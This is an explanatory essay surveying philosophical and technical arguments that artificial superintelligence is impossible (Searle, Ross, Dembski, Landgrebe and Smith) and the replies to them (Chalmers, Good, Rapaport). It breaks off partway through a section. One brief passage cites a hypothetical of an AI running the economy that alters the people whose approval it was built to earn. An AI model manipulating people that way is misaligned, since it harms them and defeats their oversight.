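# Arguments that artificial superintelligence is impossible, and the replies to them

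## What does it mean to call artificial superintelligence impossible?

Artificial superintelligence is a hypothetical machine intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term this meaning in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and much of the discussion since then has been about when such a machine might arrive and what it might do. Some philosophers, mathematicians and scientists hold that it will never arrive, because no machine can exceed human general intelligence, however long people try. Several think that no machine can even equal it.

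The dispute is older than the electronic computer. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's proposed mechanical calculating engine could originate nothing and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. The British mathematician Alan Turing replied in 1950 that machines often surprised him and that one could build a machine that learned. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, that no machine can match the human mind. Hubert Dreyfus, in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), attacked the attempt to produce intelligence from explicit rules and symbols. The most detailed recent case for impossibility is *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), by Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. They argue that mathematics cannot model a system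 as complex as the brain in a form that a computer could run. The second edition (2025) keeps the core argument.

### One task, most tasks, every task

Nobody in the debate denies that machines outperform people at single tasks. Smith said in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022) that, in confined settings with complete rules, machine learning can produce algorithms that beat people. Researchers call such a system narrow AI. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023), a reply to the book by a computer scientist at the same university, gives the example of a chess program, which cannot solve algebra problems.

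Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can handle the full range of problems people can, at least as well as they do. A superintelligence has to do much better than people in almost every area.

A machine that outperforms people at most tasks would fall between narrow AI and AGI in the full sense. The AI company OpenAI set a similar threshold in 2018, when it defined AGI by superiority at "most economically valuable work". A machine could meet that definition and still fail at things that people do without pay, such as calming a frightened child. It would transform the economy, but a critic could still maintain that AGI in the full sense is impossible. One machine's persistent failure at a task would also do little to support the critic, since a later machine may succeed.

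The word "general" is also ambiguous. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists eight notions of generality in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system performs, its capacity to learn any task, and its performance on material unlike its training data. A system can do well on one of these and badly on another, so anyone who claims that general intelligence is impossible needs to say which one they mean.

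### Logic, physics and cost

Something is logically impossible when its description contradicts itself, as with a program that both stops and runs forever. A mathematical impossibility also involves a contradiction, but it takes a proof to show it.

The standard example is the halting problem, the task of determining, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. If some program H could do this, a programmer could write a second program, D, that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. D then does the opposite, running for ever if H's output is "stops" and stopping if H's output is "runs for ever". When D is given its own text, H's output is wrong in either case, so H cannot exist, however fast the hardware or clever the programmer.

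A perpetual motion machine is physically impossible because it would violate the conservation of energy, but the idea does not contradict itself. One can describe a wheel that drives a mill forever without any supply of energy, and a universe with other laws might contain one.

Here, "impossible in principle" means that logic, mathematics or physical law rules a thing out, and "impossible in practice" means that it lies beyond any method or resources people could obtain. A road tunnel under the Atlantic is impossible in neither sense. It breaks no law of logic or nature, and although it would cost more than anyone will pay today, a richer generation might dig it. A machine that answers any typed message of 100 characters by looking up a reply in a stored table is impossible in practice. With 26 letters and a space there are 27<sup>100</sup> such messages, or about 10<sup>143</sup>, and the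 observable universe holds only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, far too few to store the table.

Landgrebe and Smith make the stronger claim. Smith calls AGI "beyond the boundary of what is even in principle achievable" by a machine, and the two compare it to perpetual motion. Rapaport objects that they cite the halting problem as their model of a mathematical impossibility but offer no proof of that kind. On his reading, they show only that no known mathematics can model such a system, and they also need the premise that no other mathematics could.

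### Never, not by this method, not soon

People who say superintelligence "won't happen" may be making quite different claims. The University at Buffalo release opened with Elon Musk's 2020 prediction that AI would surpass human intelligence within five years, and countered that this would not happen by 2025 or ever. Those are two predictions, and a person could be right that it wouldn't happen by 2025 for reasons, such as slow hardware or a lack of money, that don't show that it will never happen.

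One can also expect advanced AI to take a long time and still reject outright the claim that it will never arrive. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

Some objections apply only to a particular method. Dreyfus criticized programs that follow symbolic rules. Chalmers points out that someone can accept everything Dreyfus wrote about such programs and still think that the brain works by other mechanical processes, such as those of a network of simple connected units, and that people could build a system that uses them. Today's language models are networks of that general kind. A critic who says that superintelligence can never be built has to rule out every method, including those nobody has thought of yet. This is why arguments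 for impossibility tend to appeal to mathematics or metaphysics, and why even the complete failure of a research programme cannot establish that superintelligence is impossible.

### Computers and copies

Several of the arguments depend on what computers can do in the widest sense, which is usually described in terms of Turing's abstract machine. The machine has a tape, divided into squares that each hold one symbol or a blank, and a head that scans one square at a time. At every moment it is in one of a finite number of states. A table of rules determines, from the current state and the scanned symbol, which symbol the machine writes, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next. For example, two rules are enough to print 0 and 1 alternately without end. In state A on a blank square, the machine writes 0, moves right and enters state B. In state B on a blank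 square, it writes 1, moves right and enters state A.

A result is computable if a Turing machine can obtain it by such a step-by-step procedure, with no limit on time or tape. The number π is computable because a machine can print as many of its digits as anyone asks for. The table of 10<sup>143</sup> replies is also computable, though it is far too large to build. A proof that something is not computable is therefore a strong result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, it means that no computer people could ever build would carry out the computation.

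Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church each proposed in 1936 that this notion captures every procedure a person could carry out by following instructions. Most computer scientists accept this proposal, called the Church–Turing thesis, but it leaves open whether everything in nature follows such a procedure. Pigliucci (2013) quotes the philosopher Jack Copeland as saying that the thesis does not entail that a Turing machine can simulate the brain. Someone who argues that computers can be intelligent therefore needs a separate reason to think that what brains do is computable, while a critic who relies on uncomputable problems such as halting has to show that people can solve them.

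Simulating a system means reproducing what it does by any method, while emulating it means doing so by copying its inner workings. Suppose a child multiplies 48 by 25 on paper. A calculator that reaches 1,200 by some other method simulates her, and a program that writes the same lines and carries the same digits emulates her. Many cases fall in between, since a copy can be more or less detailed. Landgrebe and Smith hold that only an emulation of the human neurocognitive system could yield AGI. Rapaport replies that most AI researchers aim for simulation, and that a machine need only perform within the range of human ability, which includes plenty of mistakes. If he is right, a proof that nobody can copy a brain would not rule out AGI.

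### The case for possibility

The British statistician I. J. Good supplied the core of the standard argument. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good expected the first such machine by 2000, and the missed date counts only against his timetable. His argument concerns what happens once an ultraintelligent machine exists, and it does not prove that anyone can build one.

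Chalmers tried to fill that gap. He calls a system at least as intelligent as an average person AI, and one more intelligent than the most intelligent person AI+. His AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. Extra speed alone does not count as extra intelligence. Spelled out with its supporting steps, his argument runs as follows:

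1. There is such a thing as intelligence, and one system can have more of it than another.
2. The human brain is a machine, that is, a system of parts that interact according to laws.
3. People will be able to emulate this machine.
4. An emulation of it would be an AI.
5. Evolution produced human-level intelligence by mechanical means, and people can therefore produce it too.
6. So there will be AI (from 2, 3 and 4 together, or from 5 alone).
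7. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
8. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.
9. So there will be AI++.

He bases premise 7 on how engineers improve their products. Someone who creates an AI with a learning algorithm can then improve the algorithm or extend the training. He admits that brain emulation lacks this advantage, because copying a brain more faithfully doesn't make it cleverer. Emulations would have to help people find another method. Premise 8 restates Good's reasoning as a chain in which each system builds a better one.

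Chalmers allows centuries for AI to arrive and decades for each later step, and he qualifies his claims throughout with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create others, such as a nuclear war, a legal ban or a lack of interest. His argument is therefore about what people and their machines are able to do. If a permanent government ban on the research prevented superintelligence, that would not show that superintelligence is impossible.

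### Where the objections fall

Each family of objections denies a different part of this argument.

| Objection from | Premise it denies | What the objector holds |
|---|---|---|
| The nature of mind | 2 or 4 | Minds are more than physical mechanism, or a working copy of a brain would still lack a mind |
| Modelling the brain | 3 | No mathematical model can capture so complex a system |
| The limits of computation | 2 or 3 | People can do things that no computation can do |
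| Evolution | 5 | Design by people or programs cannot reproduce what evolution did |
| The idea of general intelligence | 1 or 7 | Intelligence is not a single scale, or people already stand near the top of it |
| Self-programming | 8, sometimes 7 | A program cannot write a more capable program, or the gains soon run out |

Chalmers classifies the older critics in the same way. Lucas denied that the mind is a machine. Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose denied that any computing machine could emulate human thought. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block were willing to grant that a computer could emulate human thought, but denied that it would therefore have a mind. Chalmers replies to Penrose that an artificial system need not be a computer in the ordinary sense. If the brain exploits some quantum process that no algorithm captures, engineers might build a device that exploits it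 as well. The claim that no computer could emulate human thought is therefore weaker than the claim that no machine could. He replies to Searle and Block by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, as do the definitions of AGI and superintelligence given above. A machine that outperformed everyone at science would count as intelligent on this measure whether or not it understood anything.

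The two supports for premise 6 are independent, so a critic who refutes the emulation argument must still answer the argument from evolution. Refuting both would remove two reasons to believe in AI without showing that AI cannot exist. The critic would still have to rule out machine learning, which requires neither copying a brain nor rerunning evolution. A critic who attacks only premise 8 concedes that machines somewhat above the human level could exist and disputes only how far above it they can go.

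Premise 1 may be less essential than its place in the list suggests, because Chalmers offers a second version of the argument that doesn't rely on general intelligence. This version requires an ability, such as programming, that grows when a system uses it to build its successor. It also requires that other abilities people care about, such as scientific reasoning, improve along with it. If systems that program better can create systems that program better still, and scientific reasoning improves with programming, then both will rise far beyond the human level, whether or not intelligence is a single thing.

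## Do the objections depend on rejecting materialism?

Some philosophers and scientists deny that machines could surpass people without rejecting materialism, the view that minds are wholly physical. Many people nonetheless treat the dispute over superintelligence as a dispute over materialism. They think a materialist has to accept that machines could surpass people, and that anyone who denies it must believe in something like a soul. This view combines four assumptions that a person can accept or reject separately.

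### Four assumptions

One assumption is that minds are physical. James Ross, in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (1992), denies this for formal thinking such as arithmetic and logic. The mathematician and intelligent-design advocate William Dembski, in *Artificial General Intelligence as an Idol for Destruction*, denies it for the mind as a whole. Chalmers, in *The Conscious Mind* (1996), denies it only for conscious experience, arguing that experience does not follow from the physical facts about the brain.

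Materialism is a different claim from the claim that physical processes are computable, which means that a Turing machine could work out what a physical system will do, as accurately as anyone likes. Someone can hold that the brain is nothing but matter and still doubt that it is computable, as Penrose does when he suggests that the brain exploits physics that no algorithm captures. The boldest statement of the contrary view is the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, the physicist David Deutsch's conjecture that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, point out that nobody has proved the principle, but their own objection does not need it to be false. They claim only that nobody can obtain the equations and starting conditions for the brain's dynamics, not that those dynamics would be "uncomputable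 once known".

Functionalism is the assumption that a state counts as mental because of its causes and effects, so that different materials could realise it. For a functionalist, pain is whatever state results from bodily damage and leads to wincing and avoidance, and a silicon device could be in such a state. Searle rejects functionalism because he thinks that running a program is never enough for a mind. Functionalism doesn't imply materialism, because a functionalist would have to say that a soul was in pain if it had a state with the right causes and effects.

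Dembski also disputes most scientists' assumption that unguided evolution produced the human mind. He lists three cases in which people have said that a creation surpassed its creator (Satan's rebellion, Darwinian evolution and AGI) and treats the third as idolatry. Rejecting evolution would remove one of Chalmers's two routes to AI but leave the other open, since engineers could copy a brain whatever its origin.

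### Materialists and non-materialists on both sides

Sorting people by their view of mind and their view of superintelligence gives four groups, and none of the four is empty.

| | Superintelligence is possible | Superintelligence is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| **Materialist** | Kurzweil: people are computing machines, and better ones will overtake them | Landgrebe and Smith: the mind is physical, but nobody can model so complex a system |
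| **Not a materialist** | Chalmers: experience is not physical, but machines can still become more intelligent than people | Dembski: the mind is not a mechanism, and no machine can match it |

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted since the 1990s that machines will match and then exceed human thought. The table's description of him comes from an opponent, Dembski, who moderated a 1998 discussion of Kurzweil's forthcoming book and argued against him at a 2003 conference. According to Dembski, Kurzweil expects growing computer power to let machines simulate brains, after which people will keep pace only by uploading themselves. Dembski also recalls the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's remark that the brain is a computer that happens to be made of meat.

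Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion is as firmly negative as Dembski's, but like Kurzweil they side with materialism. They describe their position, "nomological monism", as a version of strict materialism. They complain that defenders of AGI keep answering the claim that intelligence involves something non-physical, which Landgrebe and Smith say they never made.

Searle is hard to classify as either a materialist or an opponent of materialism. In his 1995 book *The Construction of Social Reality*, he describes a world made up entirely of physical particles in fields of force, in which some living systems have evolved consciousness. That places him close to the materialists, although he disliked the label. He thought that no computer could have a mind just by running a program, but he allowed that people might one day build an artificial brain that had a mind.

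To show that superintelligence is possible, a materialist therefore also needs a premise about what people can build. A non-materialist who argues that it is impossible needs a premise about what machines cannot do without the non-physical ingredient. Ross and Searle offer the two best-known arguments from the nature of mind, and we can test each by asking whether it supplies this premise about machines.

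### Ross: thought is definite, matter is not

Ross argues in three steps:

1. Some thinking has a single definite form. A person who adds is adding, and is not carrying out some other function that conflicts with addition.
2. No physical process has a form as definite as that.
3. So thinking of this kind cannot be a wholly physical process.

He supports the first step with the example of addition. Someone who adds 11 and 11 is using an operation that would have given 44 if the numbers had been 22 and 22. The operation applies to every pair of numbers, including those too long for her to write down. Even a mistake shows this, because adding wrongly is different from guessing. The same holds for logic. In the pattern "if p then q; p; therefore q", true premises never lead to a false conclusion. If there were no fact about whether a person was following that pattern or an unreliable one, there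 would be no fact about whether she had reasoned validly.

For the second step, Ross borrows an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, who invented a function called "quus". If x and y are both below 57, x quus y is their sum. Otherwise it is 5. So 52 quus 3 is 55, the same as 52 plus 3, but 68 quus 100 is 5, while 68 plus 100 is 168. If a calculator has only ever received numbers below 57, every answer it has displayed is correct for both addition and quus.

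Entering larger numbers would show the difference in this case, but one can always define another deviant function that the test would miss. Ross describes one that matches addition for 10<sup>40</sup> years and then gives results that are one too high. No calculator will last that long, and by Ross's estimate the universe won't either, so no calculator's outputs could distinguish this function from addition.

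An engineer may answer that the wiring settles the matter, since it determines what the calculator would display for sums that nobody has entered. But the wiring also determines what the calculator displays when it overflows or wears out. To say which displays would be errors, the engineer must already assume that the device is an adding machine. Ross concludes that the machine never adds and only simulates adding, as a puppet simulates walking.

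Kripke first raised the puzzle about people. He suggested that nothing in a person's past behaviour or in her head shows that she means plus and not quus, and concluded that there is no fact of the matter about which she means. Ross instead takes it as certain that people add, and infers that they are more than physical objects.

A materialist can reject the first step and say that people only approximate addition, as a door approximates a perfect rectangle. Ross thinks this gives up far too much, because logic and mathematics become impossible if nobody ever really adds or reasons validly. The denial also seems to undermine itself, because a person who says "we never perform pure addition" must have a definite function in mind, and having it in mind is the kind of thinking she denies.

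*Guest post purity of form and function* (2013), a reply to Ross, argues that it is better to deny that people think in "pure forms" than to deny that they really square numbers, since squaring a number may not require pure forms. The post also argues that Ross confuses his pure forms with mathematical functions. On this account, addition and quaddition are abstract objects that are not equivalent, and it makes no sense to ask whether the two could exist together in one process.

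A materialist who gives this reply must still explain what makes a person's activity count as adding. Arithmetic teachers distinguish a pupil who adds from one who follows a different rule by her answers, corrections and explanations. If such evidence is good enough for the pupil, it is hard to see why it could never be good enough for a machine. If it is not good enough, Ross has to rely on each person's certainty about her own thinking, which Kripke's puzzle called into question.

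The outcome of this dispute matters little for superintelligence, however, because Ross grants that a machine reliably gets the results people get, "perhaps even more reliably than we do". He compares it to a flight simulator, which trains pilots although nobody in it is flying. His deviant functions strengthen the point, because he chooses them to agree with addition on every sum anyone will ever do. A machine that only simulated mathematics in his sense could therefore still produce correct proofs faster than every living mathematician.

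In a footnote, Ross comes closer to a claim about ability. He considers an estimate that a brain can be in only finitely many states, say 10<sup>140</sup>. If thoughts were brain states, nobody could understand infinitely many of the theorems that exist, whereas Ross believes that people can in principle understand any of them. But he sets aside what he calls accidents, including a person's intelligence and how the theorem is presented. Nobody lives long enough to have 10<sup>140</sup> thoughts, so even if he is right, a machine with finitely many states could still match any actual person.

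### Searle: the room and the calculator

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, raised a different objection, about meaning. He argued that certain brain processes are enough to produce intentionality, the capacity of thoughts to be about things, but that running a computer program is never enough by itself.

To support the second, Searle imagined himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, but he has baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English for choosing which symbols to hand out in response to those that come in. In a 1990 retelling for Scientific American, he compared the rule book to the program, its writers to the programmers, the baskets to the database, and himself to the computer. People outside pass in questions, such as one about his favourite colour, and his answers are indistinguishable from those of a native speaker, yet he understands none of it. Searle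 argues that a computer does nothing that he is not doing, so no computer understands Chinese just by running a program. He concludes that symbols and rules for manipulating them (syntax) are not enough for meaning (semantics).

A common reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rule book and baskets, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do everything in his head and still not know a word of Chinese. His critics think this would only put two systems in one head. The dispute is unresolved, and it concerns only whether anything in the room understands. The story assumes that the room's Chinese is flawless, so it cannot show that a program could never converse well.

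In a companion article in the same issue of Scientific American, Paul and Patricia Churchland pointed out that if a rule book could calculate, step by step, the function that turns what a person sees and hears into what she says and does, then a suitable symbol-manipulating machine could compute it. The results of Church and Turing guarantee this, even though nobody knows what the function is. The argument again assumes that the function is computable, and the Chinese room gives no reason to doubt that.

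Searle returned to the subject in October 2014 with "What Your Computer Can't Know", a review of two books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. This time he relied on a distinction between features of the world that exist whatever anyone thinks, such as mountains, and features that depend on people's attitudes, such as money. A piece of paper is money only as long as people treat it as money.

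*Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite [biology]* (2017), a blog post, includes a long extract in which Searle applies the distinction. When a person adds 2 and 2 in her head, she is adding whether or not anyone observes her. A pocket calculator only undergoes changes of electrical state, which are real but count as computing only because some conscious being can interpret them that way. Searle said the same of a machine's intelligence, however impressive the machine. Superintelligent computers, he wrote, would have literally "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency", and so could not set out to destroy anyone.

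Several critics deny that the distinction proves this much. White argues in *Observer Relativity, Physical Properties and Computation* that Searle mistakes a fact about explanations for a fact about the things explained. Whether an explanation works can depend on how one describes the thing. "The heating came on because the room was cold" is informative in a way that "because a strip of metal bent" is not, even when both describe the same event. It doesn't follow that the thermostat's sensitivity to cold exists only for an observer.

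The philosopher Luciano Floridi, who wrote the other book under review, also argued in a letter to The New York Review of Books that information is relational in the same way as food. Whether something is food depends on both the substance and the creature that eats it, but nobody can turn sand into food by calling it food. Searle replied that all information still depends on conscious minds, either because someone is thinking it or because someone could read it. Even if Searle is right, a calculator that displays 4 for 2 + 2 is more useful than one that displays 5.

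In his review, Searle also concedes that an artificial brain might be made of "completely different physical substances", a point people often overlook. He compares it with an artificial heart, which pumps blood without muscle tissue, whereas a computer model of a heart pumps none. An artificial brain would likewise have to duplicate the brain's causal powers and not merely model them. *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025), an essay against AGI, presents his view as implying that biochemical processes are necessary for understanding, but in the review he says only that nobody yet knows how much of the biochemistry matters. He therefore objects to one way of building a mind and leaves open whether there are others.

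The comparison with the heart has its own difficulty. In *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (The Hedgehog Review, 2014), Ned O'Gorman asks whether an artificial heart can skip a beat in a moment of terror. If it can't, it duplicates only some of a heart's causal powers, but surgeons accept it because it duplicates the one the patient needs. People would need good answers and effective plans from a superintelligence. A simulated calculation still produces the right number, even though a simulated heart pumps no blood.

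### Intelligence as performance

Bostrom defines superintelligence without reference to inner life. As quoted in *Intelligence test* (2014), a review of his book, his definition concerns only "cognitive performance". A system can therefore be tested for superintelligence by giving it problems and comparing its solutions with those of the best people. Chess programs already show that a system can perform well without understanding, since they beat every human player and hardly anyone thinks they understand the game.

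Floridi accepts this separation more readily than most. In his letter he agrees with Searle that digital systems cannot think or know anything, but says they outperform people at more and more tasks while being "no cleverer than a toaster". He attributes this partly to people having rearranged the machines' surroundings to suit them. His position shows that one can deny that machines understand anything without setting any limit on what they achieve.

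Searle anticipated the reply, writing that nobody need care that a computer is not conscious if it can fly aircraft and win at chess. He insisted on consciousness because his subject was a malicious superintelligence, and he thought a machine without consciousness could not really be malicious. Hibbard (2014) answers in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* that Searle has this backwards, since the harm would come from what the machine does. A system that ran the world economy could do enormous damage without ill will, for instance by altering the people whose approval it was built to earn. A commenter in *Searle vs Bostrom crucial considerations for EA AI work*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that Searle argues from a spell-checking program on a laptop. The obvious difference between a spell-checker and a person does not show that no computational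 system could ever pursue goals in the sense that Bostrom's argument requires.

Defining intelligence by performance does not refute Searle's view of minds. He can still say that a machine that outperforms everyone has no intelligence in the ordinary sense of the word. His sense is the important one for some questions, such as whether it would be wrong to switch the machine off, which may depend on whether it feels anything. But anyone who uses the word his way has to concede that a machine without intelligence might take over the work of every scientist, which is the possibility the critics set out to exclude.

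### What a dualist would have to add

A dualist, who believes that the mind is or includes something non-physical, can still try to argue that machines cannot do everything people do. The argument works only if, among other things, the non-physical part affects what people do, and not every non-materialist thinks it does. Chalmers's case in *The Conscious Mind* relies on imaginary "zombies", physical duplicates of people that act exactly as people do but have no experience. A zombie mathematician would prove the same theorems as the original. Chalmers can therefore deny that experience is physical and still expect superintelligent machines.

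René Descartes thought that the mind moves the body through the pineal gland, a small organ in the brain. As Dembski admits, Descartes did not explain how this could work. Anyone who agrees with Descartes that the mind moves the body must also hold that, somewhere in the brain, particles move in a way that physical causes alone would not produce.

Even if a grandmaster's conscious understanding of a position helps her choose moves, chess programs find better moves without any such understanding, as far as anyone knows. To show that artificial superintelligence is impossible, the dualist therefore has to show that some tasks cannot be done without conscious understanding.

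A dualist objection needs a premise that implies machines will fail at something, and Descartes offered one in 1637. He wrote that reason is a universal instrument that can meet any contingency, while a machine needs a special arrangement of parts for each action, so no machine could have enough arrangements to act well in all the circumstances of life. This was a fair description of clockwork, but it is not true of computers, because Turing showed in 1936 that a single machine with a fixed table of rules can carry out any program written on its tape. A modern Cartesian has to claim that no program, including one that learns, could cope with everything that people cope with.

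Dembski's objection rests partly on claims about what machines can do, and these don't depend on rejecting materialism. He notes that combining several programs that each play one game gives no clue how to build a general learner. He also compares how many words machines and children learn from. A child who heard 200 words a minute without a break for ten years would hear about a billion, while the language models he discusses trained on hundreds of billions. This shows that machines and children learn differently, but a slow or wasteful learner may still end up knowing more. Dembski says that a single robot that could converse, drive safely, learn board games, play instruments, make sculptures and do plumbing would go "a long way toward AGI", so what machines achieve can count for or against his objection. A materialist could make the same prediction without appealing to a soul. Penrose,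 for example, claims that mathematicians can see truths that no program could establish, and he attributes this to unknown physics. Dembski's separate argument that a search finds only what some intelligence has put into it is also about what programs can do.

A dualist who could show that certain achievements require a soul would still have to explain why no machine could have one. In 1950, Turing considered the objection that God gives souls to people but not to machines. He replied that this seemed to limit God's power, since God could presumably give a soul to anything with a suitable brain. He added that people who built such a machine would not be creating its soul, just as parents do not create the souls of their children.

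## Can a complex system such as the brain be modelled in a computer?

Landgrebe and Smith accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics but deny that anyone can use those laws to predict what it will do. They also conclude that no machine will ever have the general abilities of a crow, let alone a human.

### The premises

In the foreword to the 2022 edition of their book, they give a simplified form of the argument:

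- A1. To build an AGI, people would need technology at least as intelligent as they are.
- A2. The only way to engineer such technology is to write software that emulates the human neurocognitive system.
- B1. To emulate a system's behaviour in software, people need a mathematical model that predicts that behaviour.
- B2. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
- B3. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
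- B4. So nobody can emulate it in software (from B1, B2 and B3).
- C. So AGI is impossible (from A2 and B4).

The argument is valid, and A1 only restates the definition of AGI, so a critic has to reject A2, B1, B2 or B3. Landgrebe and Smith also infer from C that no machine could start Good's intelligence explosion, partly because the machine would have to persuade people to help it, which would take the skill of an AGI.

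The answer depends largely on what counts as a model. The philosopher Jonathan Simon collects the book's definitions in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024). A model is "synoptic" if people can use it to build a system or emulate its behaviour, and "adequate" if it meets the requirements they have set for it. An adequate model may be inexact. For example, a forecast that is wrong by two degrees is still adequate for deciding whether to take a coat.

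Landgrebe and Smith argue that faster computers would not help. A computer executes algorithms, and an algorithm implements a mathematical model. If nobody has an adequate model of a system, a faster computer will only run an inadequate model more quickly.

### Logic systems and complex systems

They divide systems into two kinds. A logic system is one whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations and rules. A nuclear reactor in normal operation is an example, and the solar system is close enough to one for most purposes. Even a language model with hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers is a logic system in their sense, because fixed rules determine everything it does.

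A complex system has properties that they take from thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy. They list seven:

1. It evolves. Parts come and go, and new kinds of part and new kinds of behaviour appear.
2. Its interactions depend on which parts are involved. Mass and velocity are enough to chart the interactions of Newtonian bodies, but each protein in a cell has its own role, and the role can change.
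3. Several of the four basic physical forces act in it at once, which they call force overlay.
4. It is non-ergodic, meaning that averages over many cases can mislead about any single one.
5. It is driven. Energy from outside keeps it from settling into equilibrium, as food does for an animal.
6. It depends on context, because the boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps shifting.
7. It is chaotic, so that tiny differences at the start grow into large ones later.

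They hold that human intelligence has all seven. It is less clear how many a system needs to count as complex. In 2024 Landgrebe and Smith wrote that any one is enough, whereas Simon applies the argument only to systems that have all seven.

If a system needs only one of the seven properties to count as complex, B2 has counterexamples. The motion of three or more bodies under gravity can be chaotic, and no general formula gives their paths. Yet, as Simon points out, NASA calculated such paths well enough to land a spacecraft on an asteroid 200 million miles away and bring samples back to Earth. If a system needs all seven properties, these cases no longer count against B2, but no single property can establish B2 either. In their October 2026 essay, Landgrebe and Smith nevertheless rely mainly on one property, non-ergodicity.

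### A gamble that grows on average and ruins most players

A process is ergodic with respect to some quantity if the quantity's average over one long history equals its average over all possible histories. For example, someone who throws one die 6,000 times and someone who throws 6,000 dice once will both get an average close to 3.5. In symbols, if X(t) is the quantity at time t, the average of X(t) over a single history approaches E[X], its expected value across all histories, as the history gets longer.

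Landgrebe and Smith use a gamble from Ole Peters's work on economics to illustrate how this equality fails. In each round, a player's wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. A player who starts with £100 has either £150 or £60 after one round, an average of £105. After two rounds, the four equally likely results are £225, £90, £90 and £36. Their average is £110.25, although three of the four are losses.

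The players' average wealth grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. A typical player wins about as often as she loses, and one win and one loss together multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Per round, that is the square root of 0.9, or about 0.949, a loss of roughly 5%. If everyone starts with £100, the average after 100 rounds is £100 × 1.05<sup>100</sup>, or more than £13,000, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has £100 × 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 52 pence. The average is so high because of a few players with very large winnings.

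People can model the gamble completely, even though a player who judged her own prospects by the average would be making a serious mistake. The rule fits in one sentence, and the probability of every outcome follows from it. For example, a player needs at least 56 wins in 100 rounds to finish ahead, and about 14% of players will get them. The person who expected to gain 5% a round was wrong because she used the wrong average, not because the mathematics didn't exist.

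Landgrebe and Smith concede that the example "does not generalise to real complex systems". The gamble therefore illustrates non-ergodicity but gives no reason to think that it prevents modelling. By their 2024 standard, one property is enough to make a system complex, so the gamble would count as a complex system, yet people have a perfect model of it. If the brain is different, that must be because of other properties on the list, most plausibly the first and sixth. The rules of the gamble never change, whereas a living system keeps acquiring new parts, behaviour and surroundings.

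### From non-ergodicity to unfamiliar data

The 2026 essay connects non-ergodicity to machine learning through the standard theory of learning from examples. A developer collects n examples, each consisting of an input x and the correct output y. The training procedure adjusts a function f so as to reduce its average error on them:

(1/n) × [ℓ(f(x<sub>1</sub>), y<sub>1</sub>) + … + ℓ(f(x<sub>n</sub>), y<sub>n</sub>)]

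Here ℓ measures how far the output f(x) is from the correct one. The developer wants a low expected error on cases the system will meet later. The average over the examples is a sound estimate of that error only if the later cases come from the same probability distribution as the examples. If a program learned to sort insurance claims from ten years of storms and burglaries, its average error on those claims is not a sound estimate of its error on a new kind of claim, such as one for a drone accident.

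Landgrebe and Smith then argue that human intelligence and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so the data a system receives in use will always include something its training data lacked. They conclude that excellent results in training and testing guarantee nothing about later performance, and that no sample of human behaviour can be adequate.

Non-ergodicity does not always imply that the data will change. Suppose someone picks at random between two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that does so 10% of the time, and tosses the chosen coin forever. The process is non-ergodic because the average over all possible histories is 50% heads, while the share of heads in any single history approaches either 90% or 10%. Yet the probabilities governing the procedure never change, and a program that learned from many such histories could identify the coin from the first few tosses.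 After three heads in a row, the odds are 729 to 1 that it is the coin that favours heads. Conversely, data can change even when the process is ergodic, as when a casino replaces one fair roulette wheel with another that has more numbers.

Changes in data are a real problem for machine learning, whatever their connection with ergodicity, and the world does produce new situations. But the lack of a guarantee that a learner will handle them does not prove that it will fail. It may handle an unfamiliar case well because the case shares some structure with familiar ones. People have no such guarantee either. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the brain responds adequately to new situations "without any preparation", and that this is what they mean by intelligence. The question is then how well a given learner performs, which the mathematics of sampling cannot settle in advance.

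In their 2024 discussion of conversation, Landgrebe and Smith argue that after a few exchanges a conversation could have gone in more ways than there are stars in the galaxy, so nobody could collect the data to train a system for it. Chess also has far more possible positions than the galaxy has stars, yet programs play well in positions nobody has ever reached, because they use regularities instead of looking moves up in a list. Landgrebe and Smith attribute successes in games to complete rules, which conversation lacks, and to a small phase space, the set of all states a system can be in. If they are right about this difference, the obstacle is again the changing rules, and the number of possible conversations adds nothing to it.

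### If physics is computable

Physicalists can reply that the brain is a finite physical system, so by the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle a universal computer can simulate it. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), a reader's review of the first edition, cites the principle as one reason to leave open whether machines can have general intelligence.

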